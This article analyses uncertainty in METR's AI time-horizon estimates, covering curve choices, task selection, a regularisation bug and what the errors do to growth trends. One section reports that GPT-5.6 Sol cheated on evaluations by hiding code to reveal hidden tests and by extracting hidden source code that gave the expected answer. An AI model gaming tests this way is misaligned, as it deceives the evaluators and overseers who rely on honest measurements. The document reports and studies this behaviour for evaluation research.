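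Opus 4.5's results on the five RE-Bench problems are a real example. METR lists its success rates on four of them as 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and it passed every run on the fifth, so its average is 40%. If it had passed every run on the problem it always failed, its average would have been 60%. With a slope of 0.6 and no other tasks, that would make its horizon 2.5 times as long.

In METR's actual fit, one task has a much smaller effect because all the other tasks also shape the curve. An agent's results on one-hour tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%, even if that crossing is at five hours. This makes the estimate more stable but more dependent on the assumption that the success rate falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer.

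### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

Like the longest tasks, tasks of one to four hours are scarce. In December 2025, a critic pointed out that TH1.0 had only 14 tasks in this range, where the leading models' horizons had grown that year. The critic thought this was far too few to support the conclusions people drew about AI timelines or which company was ahead.

In the earlier illustration with GPT-5's mix of results, 14 tasks with six runs each would give a 95% interval extending a factor of 2.8 in each direction. METR's intervals for models in that range were closer to a factor of two, partly because the fitted curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks.

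The critic's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It passed almost 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, plus or minus about 15 points, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. The critic attributed the short horizon to the tasks of two to four hours, where the model passed none. There were only six of these, and most were cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic may have been cautious about training models for cybersecurity, so the low score may partly reflect the subject of the tasks rather than their length. This is speculative, but a different set of six tasks could easily have given a longer horizon.

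The critic also warned that AI developers could raise their models' horizons by training on tasks similar to those in HCAST, because METR has published a short description of each one. Many of the tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity or training machine learning models. The critic didn't accuse any company of targeting METR's results, and noted that companies have their own reasons to improve those skills.

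A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the growth trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The employee tried a straight line instead and still found exponential growth, although some of the fits were poor and had huge error bars.

Another reader estimated horizons without assuming one curve for the whole suite. This method estimates the agent's success rate at each task length mainly from tasks of similar length. The confidence interval is the range of lengths at which the data are compatible with a 50% success rate, and the reader used its middle value to plot the trend. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, but the overall trend was similar.

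The wider intervals support the critic's point about individual models, since a method that relies on nearby tasks has less data. The trend is less sensitive because it covers a large range of horizons. Neither reply addresses the concern that training on similar tasks could raise newer models' results at every length.

Kwa acknowledged in January 2026 that METR had originally had enough tasks, but now had too few longer than two hours to evaluate future models. TH1.1 came out later that month with 17 more tasks of at least eight hours.

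## Estimates near and beyond the longest tasks

When an agent passes most of a task suite, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve and on the scoring of a few runs. METR estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but reasonable changes to the analysis lower this to 9, 8 or 7 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the estimate is 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

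### How short tasks change a long horizon

A weak agent fails many tasks longer than its horizon, and those failures show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 has few such failures, because the suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and it passes many of them. The estimated slope of its decline therefore depends largely on its results on shorter tasks.

As a test, Barry's March 2026 note for METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

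The two pairs of horizons are enough to reconstruct both curves approximately:

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, all tasks under 15 minutes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The second curve is steeper, so it starts higher and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The real results rule it out because Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them. If an agent fails one of ten runs on such tasks, for example, that result is about 39 times more probable under a curve that predicts 90% success than under one that predicts 99.9%. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

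The same adjustment did not substantially change any other model's 50% horizon. Barry thinks Opus 4.6 was the exception because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. He also found that dropping the very short SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that affect the estimates are probably on HCAST tasks of a few minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Under METR's curve, which has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, the odds of failure rise about tenfold over that range. If two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones, agents will fail more two-minute tasks than a steep curve predicts, which would flatten the fit and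 lengthen the horizons of strong agents.

### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code made every curve flatter still. Instead of choosing the best-fitting horizon and slope β, it maximised:

C × L − β²

L is the weighted log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the results, and C was 10. A steeper curve has a larger β², so the penalty flattened the curve and made the fit slightly worse. A completely flat curve would mean that task length had no effect on success. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularisation and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but Barry says it wasn't well motivated here. METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

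An invented example shows the effect on strong and weak agents. Suppose the penalty reduces the slope from 0.60 to 0.55 per doubling while each agent's predicted success on two-hour tasks stays the same:

| Agent | 50% horizon at a slope of 0.60 | 50% horizon at a slope of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: passes 75% of two-hour tasks | 7.1 hours | 8.0 hours |
| Weak: passes 25% of two-hour tasks | 34 minutes | 30 minutes |

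The strong agent's 80% horizon falls slightly, from 86 minutes to 84. In METR's data, the penalty likewise lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones, and generally shortened 80% horizons. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the mistake had raised them by up to 25%.

Horizons published before the fix therefore can't be compared directly with those published after it. METR's January 2026 figures of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 were calculated with the penalty, while the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 was calculated without it. On these figures, Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.2 times as long as Opus 4.5's. If the fix lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20%, the ratio would be 2.8. METR added Opus 4.6 to its web page on 20 February, before the fix, so that model's first published value also came from the uncorrected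 code.

### Other success curves

Fixing the penalty still leaves the assumption that success follows a logistic curve. Barry tried several alternatives, most of them designed to make a few failures on easy tasks less influential:

- **Shared slope.** All agents have the same slope, and only their horizons differ.
- **Reliability ceiling.** The logistic curve is multiplied by 0.995, so an agent always has at least a 1 in 200 chance of failure. Barry based this loosely on research that suggests people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. In another version, he also let the success probability vary between tasks of equal length.
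- **Cauchy curve.** This S-shaped curve approaches 100% much more slowly. With the same steepness at the 50% point, it predicts 94% success where the logistic curve predicts 99.9%.
- **Weibull curve.** In this curve from survival analysis, failing a task takes the place of death.
- **Squared error.** The curve minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success. A failure then costs about four times as much at a predicted 99.9% as at 50%, compared with ten times under METR's method.
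- **Non-parametric methods.** These assume no particular formula. The simplest is a rolling average over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factof about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of about 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%. Other models' results generally varied less.

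Reversing the noise corrections that Barry published for four of the curves gives their approximate original estimates:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

The reliability ceiling made little difference, perhaps because Opus 4.6 fails easy tasks more often than once in 200 runs. The shared slope had a much larger effect. It is about 0.58 per doubling, compared with 0.41 when Opus 4.6 has its own slope. If Opus 4.6's success rate does fall unusually slowly as tasks get longer, the longer horizon from its own slope is correct. If the flat slope comes from chance and a few failures on easy tasks, 8 hours 20 minutes is the better estimate.

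### Predicting held-out task families

One way to choose between curves is to check how well they predict results they haven't been fitted to. Barry did this with a leave-one-family-out test:

1. Take one agent and remove all its runs on one family of similar tasks.
2. Fit the curve to its remaining runs.
3. Predict its success rate on each task in the missing family.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual results, using both squared error and log-likelihood.
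5. Repeat for every family and every agent, then combine the scores.

He removed whole families because otherwise an agent's results on one task would reveal too much about its results on a similar task.

The shared slope had the smallest errors on both measures. Barry started by pulling each agent's slope towards the average instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, until all the slopes were the same. Estimating a separate slope for each agent seems to add more noise than useful information. The Weibull curve, one of the non-parametric methods and most of the logistic versions did about equally well.

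This is good evidence that the flat slope of Opus 4.6 is partly noise, but it isn't decisive. Most of the held-out tasks are much shorter than eight hours, so a curve can score well in this test without accurately predicting the task length at which a strong agent's success rate falls to 50%. The test also can't check predictions for tasks longer than any in the suite.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. Their horizon estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard ones. They found that the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in a straight line, as METR assumes. A horizon that grows from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one that grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are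 tenfold increases.

### Leaving out the public tasks

The statements and solutions of 34 of METR's tasks are public: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. A model could have seen these in training, although each public listing includes a request that developers not train on them. Barry therefore recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks.

Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The reason was its results on RE-Bench, which were much better than those of Opus 4.5 on four of the five problems:

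| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Running a model on coding problems, in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting the best model size from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks such as these, so passing nearly every run raises the estimated horizon. Outside RE-Bench, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on only one public task, an HCAST task about finding formulas that fit data, where the success rate rose from 0% to 83%.

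Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The goal in these problems is to get the best possible score, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine and that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

The private tasks aren't clearly a better basis for the estimate, because without RE-Bench probably every long task has only an estimated human time. But using the private tasks with a shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 5 hours 45 minutes, less than half the published figure. If we also correct for errors in human times, all four curves in the earlier table give between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes.

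Barry notes that the alternatives he explored generally give results within METR's wide confidence intervals, and he still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of his changes lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, so judging by curve fitting alone, the 12-hour estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour warning

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its web page. It gave the 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

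The warning is about the task suite, so it applies to any agent this strong. METR had said in January that TH1.1 contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't help much, because the suite would still lack tasks long enough to show where an agent's success rate falls below half.

METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is easier to support with data because the suite has tasks well above and below that length. Naam gives it as about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of horizon forecasts. The figure still depends on the choice of curve, which changed the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 by a factor of two.

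METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time. A few broken tasks could also change the estimates considerably.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

An agent near the end of the suite is even harder to rate when some of its successes come from cheating. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

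METR's estimates differ greatly according to how it scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

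Changing the scores of a few runs can have this effect because the crossing point moves quickly once an agent passes about half of the longest tasks. Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks. It also makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks, with nine honest successes, seven honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. The curve then passes through the success rates at these two lengths:

| Treatment of the four runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Slope per doubling | 50% horizon |
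|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.40 | 11 hours |
| Leave out | 9 of 16 (56%) | 0.28 | 30 hours |
| Count as successes | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0.19 | 150 hours |

In the first row, success falls below half before 16 hours, so the crossing lies between the two groups of tasks. In the other rows, the agent passes more than half of even the longest tasks, so the horizon comes from extending a flat curve to task lengths with no results.

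In METR's real data, excluding the cheating runs also left no results for several of the long tasks that most influenced the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval around the 71-hour estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also notes that METR's standard method puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview.

None of the three methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure underrates the model if it could have solved the task but found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out works only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but an agent may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so new runs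 with stricter instructions could be more informative than any rescoring of the old ones.

METR used other evidence, namely the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a judgement that relies on the trend can't also be independent evidence for it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

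### When to report a lower bound

A lower bound is the right estimate to report when the results rule out short horizons but can't distinguish between long ones. In the earlier example, if the four cheating runs had been genuine successes, the agent would have passed 65% of its 16-hour runs. "More than 16 hours" would then be a fair summary of the results, while an estimate of 150 hours would depend entirely on the assumed curve.

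If an agent still passes most of the longest tasks, the result shows only that its time horizon is longer than those tasks, just as a person giving up on a task after eight hours shows only that they would have needed more than eight hours to finish it.

The bound also has to allow for chance. With 13 successes in 20 independent runs, the 95% interval for the agent's true success rate is about 43% to 82%, so its horizon could still be below 16 hours. The interval would be even wider if the long tasks came from the same family. To report 16 hours as a firm lower bound, an evaluator would need enough varied tasks near that length to show that the agent's true success rate on them is above 50%.

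METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is better understood as an estimate at the limit of what the task suite can measure than as a firm lower bound, since the 95% interval starts at 8.5 hours. The 8.5-hour figure is a lower limit that allows for the choice of tasks.

A lower bound is less useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, because even the lower limits depend on the scoring. The lowest is 5 hours, less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. METR would have to resolve the cheating before it could make a much stronger claim from these runs.

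### Longer tasks and other measurements in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR released on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

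The longer tasks address the main reason for the 16-hour warning, but human times remain uncertain because an estimate for a very long task may be even less accurate than one for an eight-hour task. Horizons from the new tasks also aren't directly comparable with those from TH1.1. When METR introduced TH1.1, it concluded that even the tasks added in that version probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the earlier ones.

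The open-ended tasks test work that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model could therefore have a horizon of many hours on coding tasks and a much shorter one on research that needs judgement. If METR combined both kinds of task in one curve, the horizon would depend on how many of each it included. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons for benchmarks that add longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues include time horizon diagnostics in their report.

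*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the same month, suggests that some existing horizons may be too short. Including people's failed attempts when estimating task lengths raised horizons by 28–47%, the opposite direction from the changes that lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. An error that affected every task in the same direction, and was as large as the usual difference between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis needs independent checking because AI wrote practically all the code and it was published as a forum post.

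Some forecasters estimate horizons from other benchmarks to avoid the limits of the suite. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Naam, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra ECI points among models that METR has measured. Forecasters can extend that relationship to stronger models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such figures don't add evidence about very long tasks, because the relationship comes from METR's existing horizons and may not continue beyond them.

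Naam compares these projections with records of real work at AI companies. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons projected from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long.

OpenAI's figures also give a rough 50% horizon. Its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In March, the figures had been 23% and 13%. A logistic curve through the newer figures, with each placed at the middle of its time range, crosses 50% at about 2 hours 15 minutes.

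These company figures don't measure the error in METR's horizons, because the work is different. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and their lengths are based on how long they take people who are new to the work. A model could therefore have a horizon beyond 16 hours on METR's tasks and one of about two hours on a company's own research.

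## What the errors do to comparisons and growth trends

If one model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the long-run growth trend barely changes, but an estimate of recent growth can change by more than half. The effect is smaller when the trend covers many doublings, and it disappears if every model's horizon is wrong by the same factor.

### Comparing two models

Agents attempt the same tasks, so they share much of the error that comes from which tasks METR happened to include. If the suite's four-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, all agents with horizons near four hours get horizons that are too long, but the ratio between their horizons changes much less.

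Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 30 tasks of equal length. Both pass 12 of them and both fail another 12. On the remaining six, A passes five and B passes one. A therefore passes 57% of the tasks and B passes 43%. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, A's horizon is about 1.9 times as long as B's. The uncertainty in that ratio depends on whether the calculation takes account of the shared tasks:

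| Calculation | Standard error of the difference in success | 95% interval for the ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the results as two unrelated samples of 30 tasks | 12.8 points | 0.6 to 5.9 |
| Compares the agents task by task | 7.8 points | 0.9 to 3.8 |

Comparing task by task gives a narrower interval, but the ratio could still be below 1, so 30 tasks aren't enough to be confident that A is better. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that error bars are "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

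METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals leave out the correlation between models' errors. Two models' intervals can overlap widely even if one model does better on nearly every task where their results differ. A better comparison would draw the same tasks for both models in each bootstrap round and record the ratio of their horizons.

Errors that affect only one model don't cancel when models are compared. For example, leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changed most other models' horizons by only 5–10%.

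### When all human times are wrong by the same factor

The doubling time between two models is:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

An error that makes every human time 25% too long cancels in this ratio, so the doubling time and the ranking stay the same.

These errors do change forecast dates, because they make the trend reach any given length earlier or later. At 196 days per doubling, correcting a 25% overestimate would delay the forecast date for one-month horizons by about 63 days. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler considered an error of 2.3 times possible if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error that large would move the date by nearly eight months.

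Real differences between kinds of work can have the same effect. In 2025, METR compared horizons across domains and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its visual interface than for software and reasoning tasks. Horizons in both groups were growing at similar rates, so computer use was about two years behind.

### One wrong horizon over a long or short period

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of 719 minutes. That is a 205-fold increase, or 7.7 doublings, in 1,059 days, so the doubling time is about 138 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is half the published figure, there were 6.7 doublings and the doubling time is about 159 days.

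Between GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled only 1.7 times in 182 days, or about once every 104 days. Halving the horizon of Opus 4.6 removes one of those doublings and raises the doubling time to 243 days.

The same calculation works for the corrections in Barry's March 2026 note:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
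|---|---|---|
| 719 minutes (published) | 138 days | 104 days |
| 458 minutes (corrected for noise in human times) | 151 days | 166 days |
| 431 minutes (private tasks only) | 153 days | 180 days |
| 360 minutes (half the published value) | 159 days | 243 days |
| 1,438 minutes (twice the published value) | 122 days | 66 days |

The table adjusts only Opus 4.6. This is reasonable for the noise correction, which Barry found had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The private-task figure leaves out the smaller changes to GPT-4 and GPT-5.

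All these doubling times are illustrative, because METR calculated the horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 before it fixed the regularisation mistake in March 2026. If the fix lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be 88 days instead of 104.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of all the models that set a record when they came out, so one wrong value has less influence than in a trend calculated from two models. With 11 models evenly spaced in time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, halving the last horizon would raise the doubling time from 138 to about 147 days. Halving the last three would raise it to about 161 days, slightly more than in the two-model calculation. Using more models therefore reduces the effect of errors in individual horizons, but not of an error common to all the recent ones.

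### Errors that differ between weak and strong models

An error in human times changes the measured growth rate if it gets larger as tasks get longer. Kwa noted that the suite's wide range of task lengths (a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings) limits the effect on the long-run trend. Suppose the human times are correct for the shortest tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, reaching twice the true value for the longest. The true range is then 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 196 days should be 212 days. If the times for the longest tasks are four times the true value, it should be 231 days.

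Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised the concern that METR could be wrong about how much growth sped up in 2025 if it systematically overestimates or underestimates the lengths of the untimed long tasks. Leading models began to pass more of those tasks that year.

Two models show how large this effect could be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later and has one of 320 minutes. Suppose the first value is correct but errors in the long tasks make the second wrong by a factor of two:

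| True horizon of Opus 4.5 | Doubling time between the models |
|---|---|
| 160 minutes | 193 days |
| 320 minutes | 113 days |
| 640 minutes | 80 days |

In the first row, growth between these models did not accelerate beyond the long-run rate. In the last row, it accelerated even more than in METR's figures. The time estimates for the untimed tasks would probably have to be off by more than a factor of two to halve Opus 4.5's horizon, because its curve also depends on many shorter tasks with real baselines.

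The simplest test is to drop the tasks without measured human times and recalculate the trend. *Think Fast* did this for the horizons that models reach without writing out their reasoning, and the doubling time stayed about the same. Those horizons are much shorter, so this is weak evidence about tasks that take all day. METR can't do the test properly for long tasks because only five of its timed tasks take eight hours or more.

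Assuming the wrong slope for the success curve can also distort estimates of growth. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR's comparison of domains had to assume a slope, and it used 0.6 per doubling of task length. Suppose a benchmark's tasks are all equally long, and leading models go from passing 20% to passing 80% in a year. With a slope of 0.6, their time horizon doubled 4.6 times, or once every 79 days. If the true slope is 1.2, it doubled only 2.3 times, or once every 158 days.

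METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark for which it had enough data to fit the slope. The true slope was much steeper than 0.6, so the assumed slope made OpenAI's o4-mini look far ahead of weaker models when it was only somewhat ahead, and the approximate trend grew too fast.

### How the new suite changed the trend

METR's move to TH1.1 shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the trend. The horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the two original versions of GPT-4 fell. The March 2023 version went from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, a drop of 35%, and the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, a drop of 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, growth looked faster:

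| Models included | Doubling time on TH1.0 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) | Growth per year on TH1.0 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days (partly TH1.0 data) | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

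The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days partly because METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It combined those models' TH1.0 horizons with the TH1.1 horizons of later models, so the earliest part of the trend couldn't change.

GPT-4's lower horizon also makes the fitted line since 2023 much steeper, because GPT-4 comes at the start of that period. It has little effect on the slope since 2019, because GPT-4 is near the middle of that period. When the doubling time is calculated from only GPT-5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the new horizons shorten it from 188 to 148 days.

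The new evaluation software can't explain the drop for the March 2023 version, because METR ran that version on the new tasks with the old software. The remaining possible causes are the new tasks and chance variation between runs. Some of the change in the overall trend may also come from the choice of models, since METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33, leaving out those that were no longer available or were too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

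The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old 95% interval. As METR acknowledges, this offers limited reassurance. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1.0, 102 of them unchanged. With so much overlap, chance alone should usually cause a smaller change. METR says a slightly different trend is a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

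METR's suite changed again in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The 110-day doubling time is longer than the 89 days on TH1.1, but this doesn't show that growth has slowed, because both the tasks and the models have changed.

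### Whether growth is exponential

METR's trend assumes exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time. Moss, who also questioned METR's 80% horizons, fitted four growth paths to the TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. In one, ability rises linearly over time, so horizons grow exponentially. In two others, a quadratic and a power law, growth keeps speeding up, and in the fourth, ability levels off.

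All four paths fitted about equally well, with the same average squared error (0.067) and very close scores for predicting results left out of the fit. They gave similar horizons for existing models but very different forecasts. The path that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month. The accelerating paths reached very long horizons sooner than the exponential one, by about 1.7 years in an example with a threshold of 125 years of human work.

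An invented example shows why exponential and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart. Suppose horizons grow 48-fold in two years, either exponentially, doubling every 130 days, or at an accelerating rate, with the doubling time gradually falling from 160 to 110 days. If the two paths start and end at the same values, they never differ by more than about 20% in between. The uncertainty in a single horizon is often a factor of two, so data from a couple of dozen models could easily fit both paths. If both continue for another two years, however, the accelerating path ends up 4.2 times as high as the exponential one.

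Adding data from before 2023 did not clearly separate the paths. Moss repeated the analysis with models going back to 2019, and the fits were still similar, although a METR author had suggested that some of Moss's alternatives would fit the earlier models poorly. No smooth path matched the whole period well, because growth seems to change speed around 2024.

METR says that an exponential trend fits the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. A linear trend would add the same number of minutes each year, while a hyperbolic trend would make horizons infinite by a fixed date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that a logistic trend looks exponential at first, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of where growth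 levels off.

METR's comparison therefore rules out some extreme alternatives but not a gradual acceleration. METR and Moss largely agree that the data can't show where growth would level off. But METR prefers the exponential until there is evidence against it, while Moss thinks forecasts depend mainly on what the forecaster already believed about future growth.

Kwa also expects growth to eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do any human task would have an infinite horizon. He notes that forecasts are very sensitive to how growth speeds up. In the forecasting group AI Futures' model, changing how quickly successive doublings get easier moves the predicted arrival of an AI that could take over all coding at an AI company from 2028 to 2050.

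### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Even if horizons grow exponentially, each doubling may not represent the same improvement. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, but the flexible curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Their basic formula is:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope shared by all the AI models and t is the task's human time. The function f is the flexible curve, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can bend but can't fall as tasks get longer. The shared-slope curve that Barry tried uses a straight line, log₂ t, instead of f(log₂ t). An AI model's 50% horizon is the human time at which β × f(log₂ t) equals α.

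In the flat range, a small gain in ability makes the horizon much longer. If f rose only a quarter as fast there, an improvement that normally doubles the horizon would make it 16 times as long, enough to cover the whole range from 2 to 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian compared success rates at fixed task lengths. The AI model with a 15-minute horizon had only slightly higher estimated success rates than the one with a four-minute horizon, at every length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Other increases in horizon by a similar multiple came with much larger improvements in success rates. A true horizon would therefore rise sharply as AI models crossed the range of task lengths over which difficulty barely increases, even if their ability improved steadily.

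Like Barry, they tested their curves on task families left out of the fit, but left out about a fifth of the 79 families at a time. The simpler version of their model replaces only the straight line. The fuller version also accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length and for the correlation between runs.

They scored the predictions in four ways: one score was based on log-likelihood, one on squared error, and two tested the 50% and 80% horizons directly. In the 50% test, an estimate lost points whenever the AI model failed a task shorter than its estimated horizon or passed a longer one. Combining each score with three ways of weighting the tasks made 12 measures.

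Both new versions did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's standard curve on 11. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The old and new curves were nearly identical for the strongest models, so this correction does little to settle the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6.

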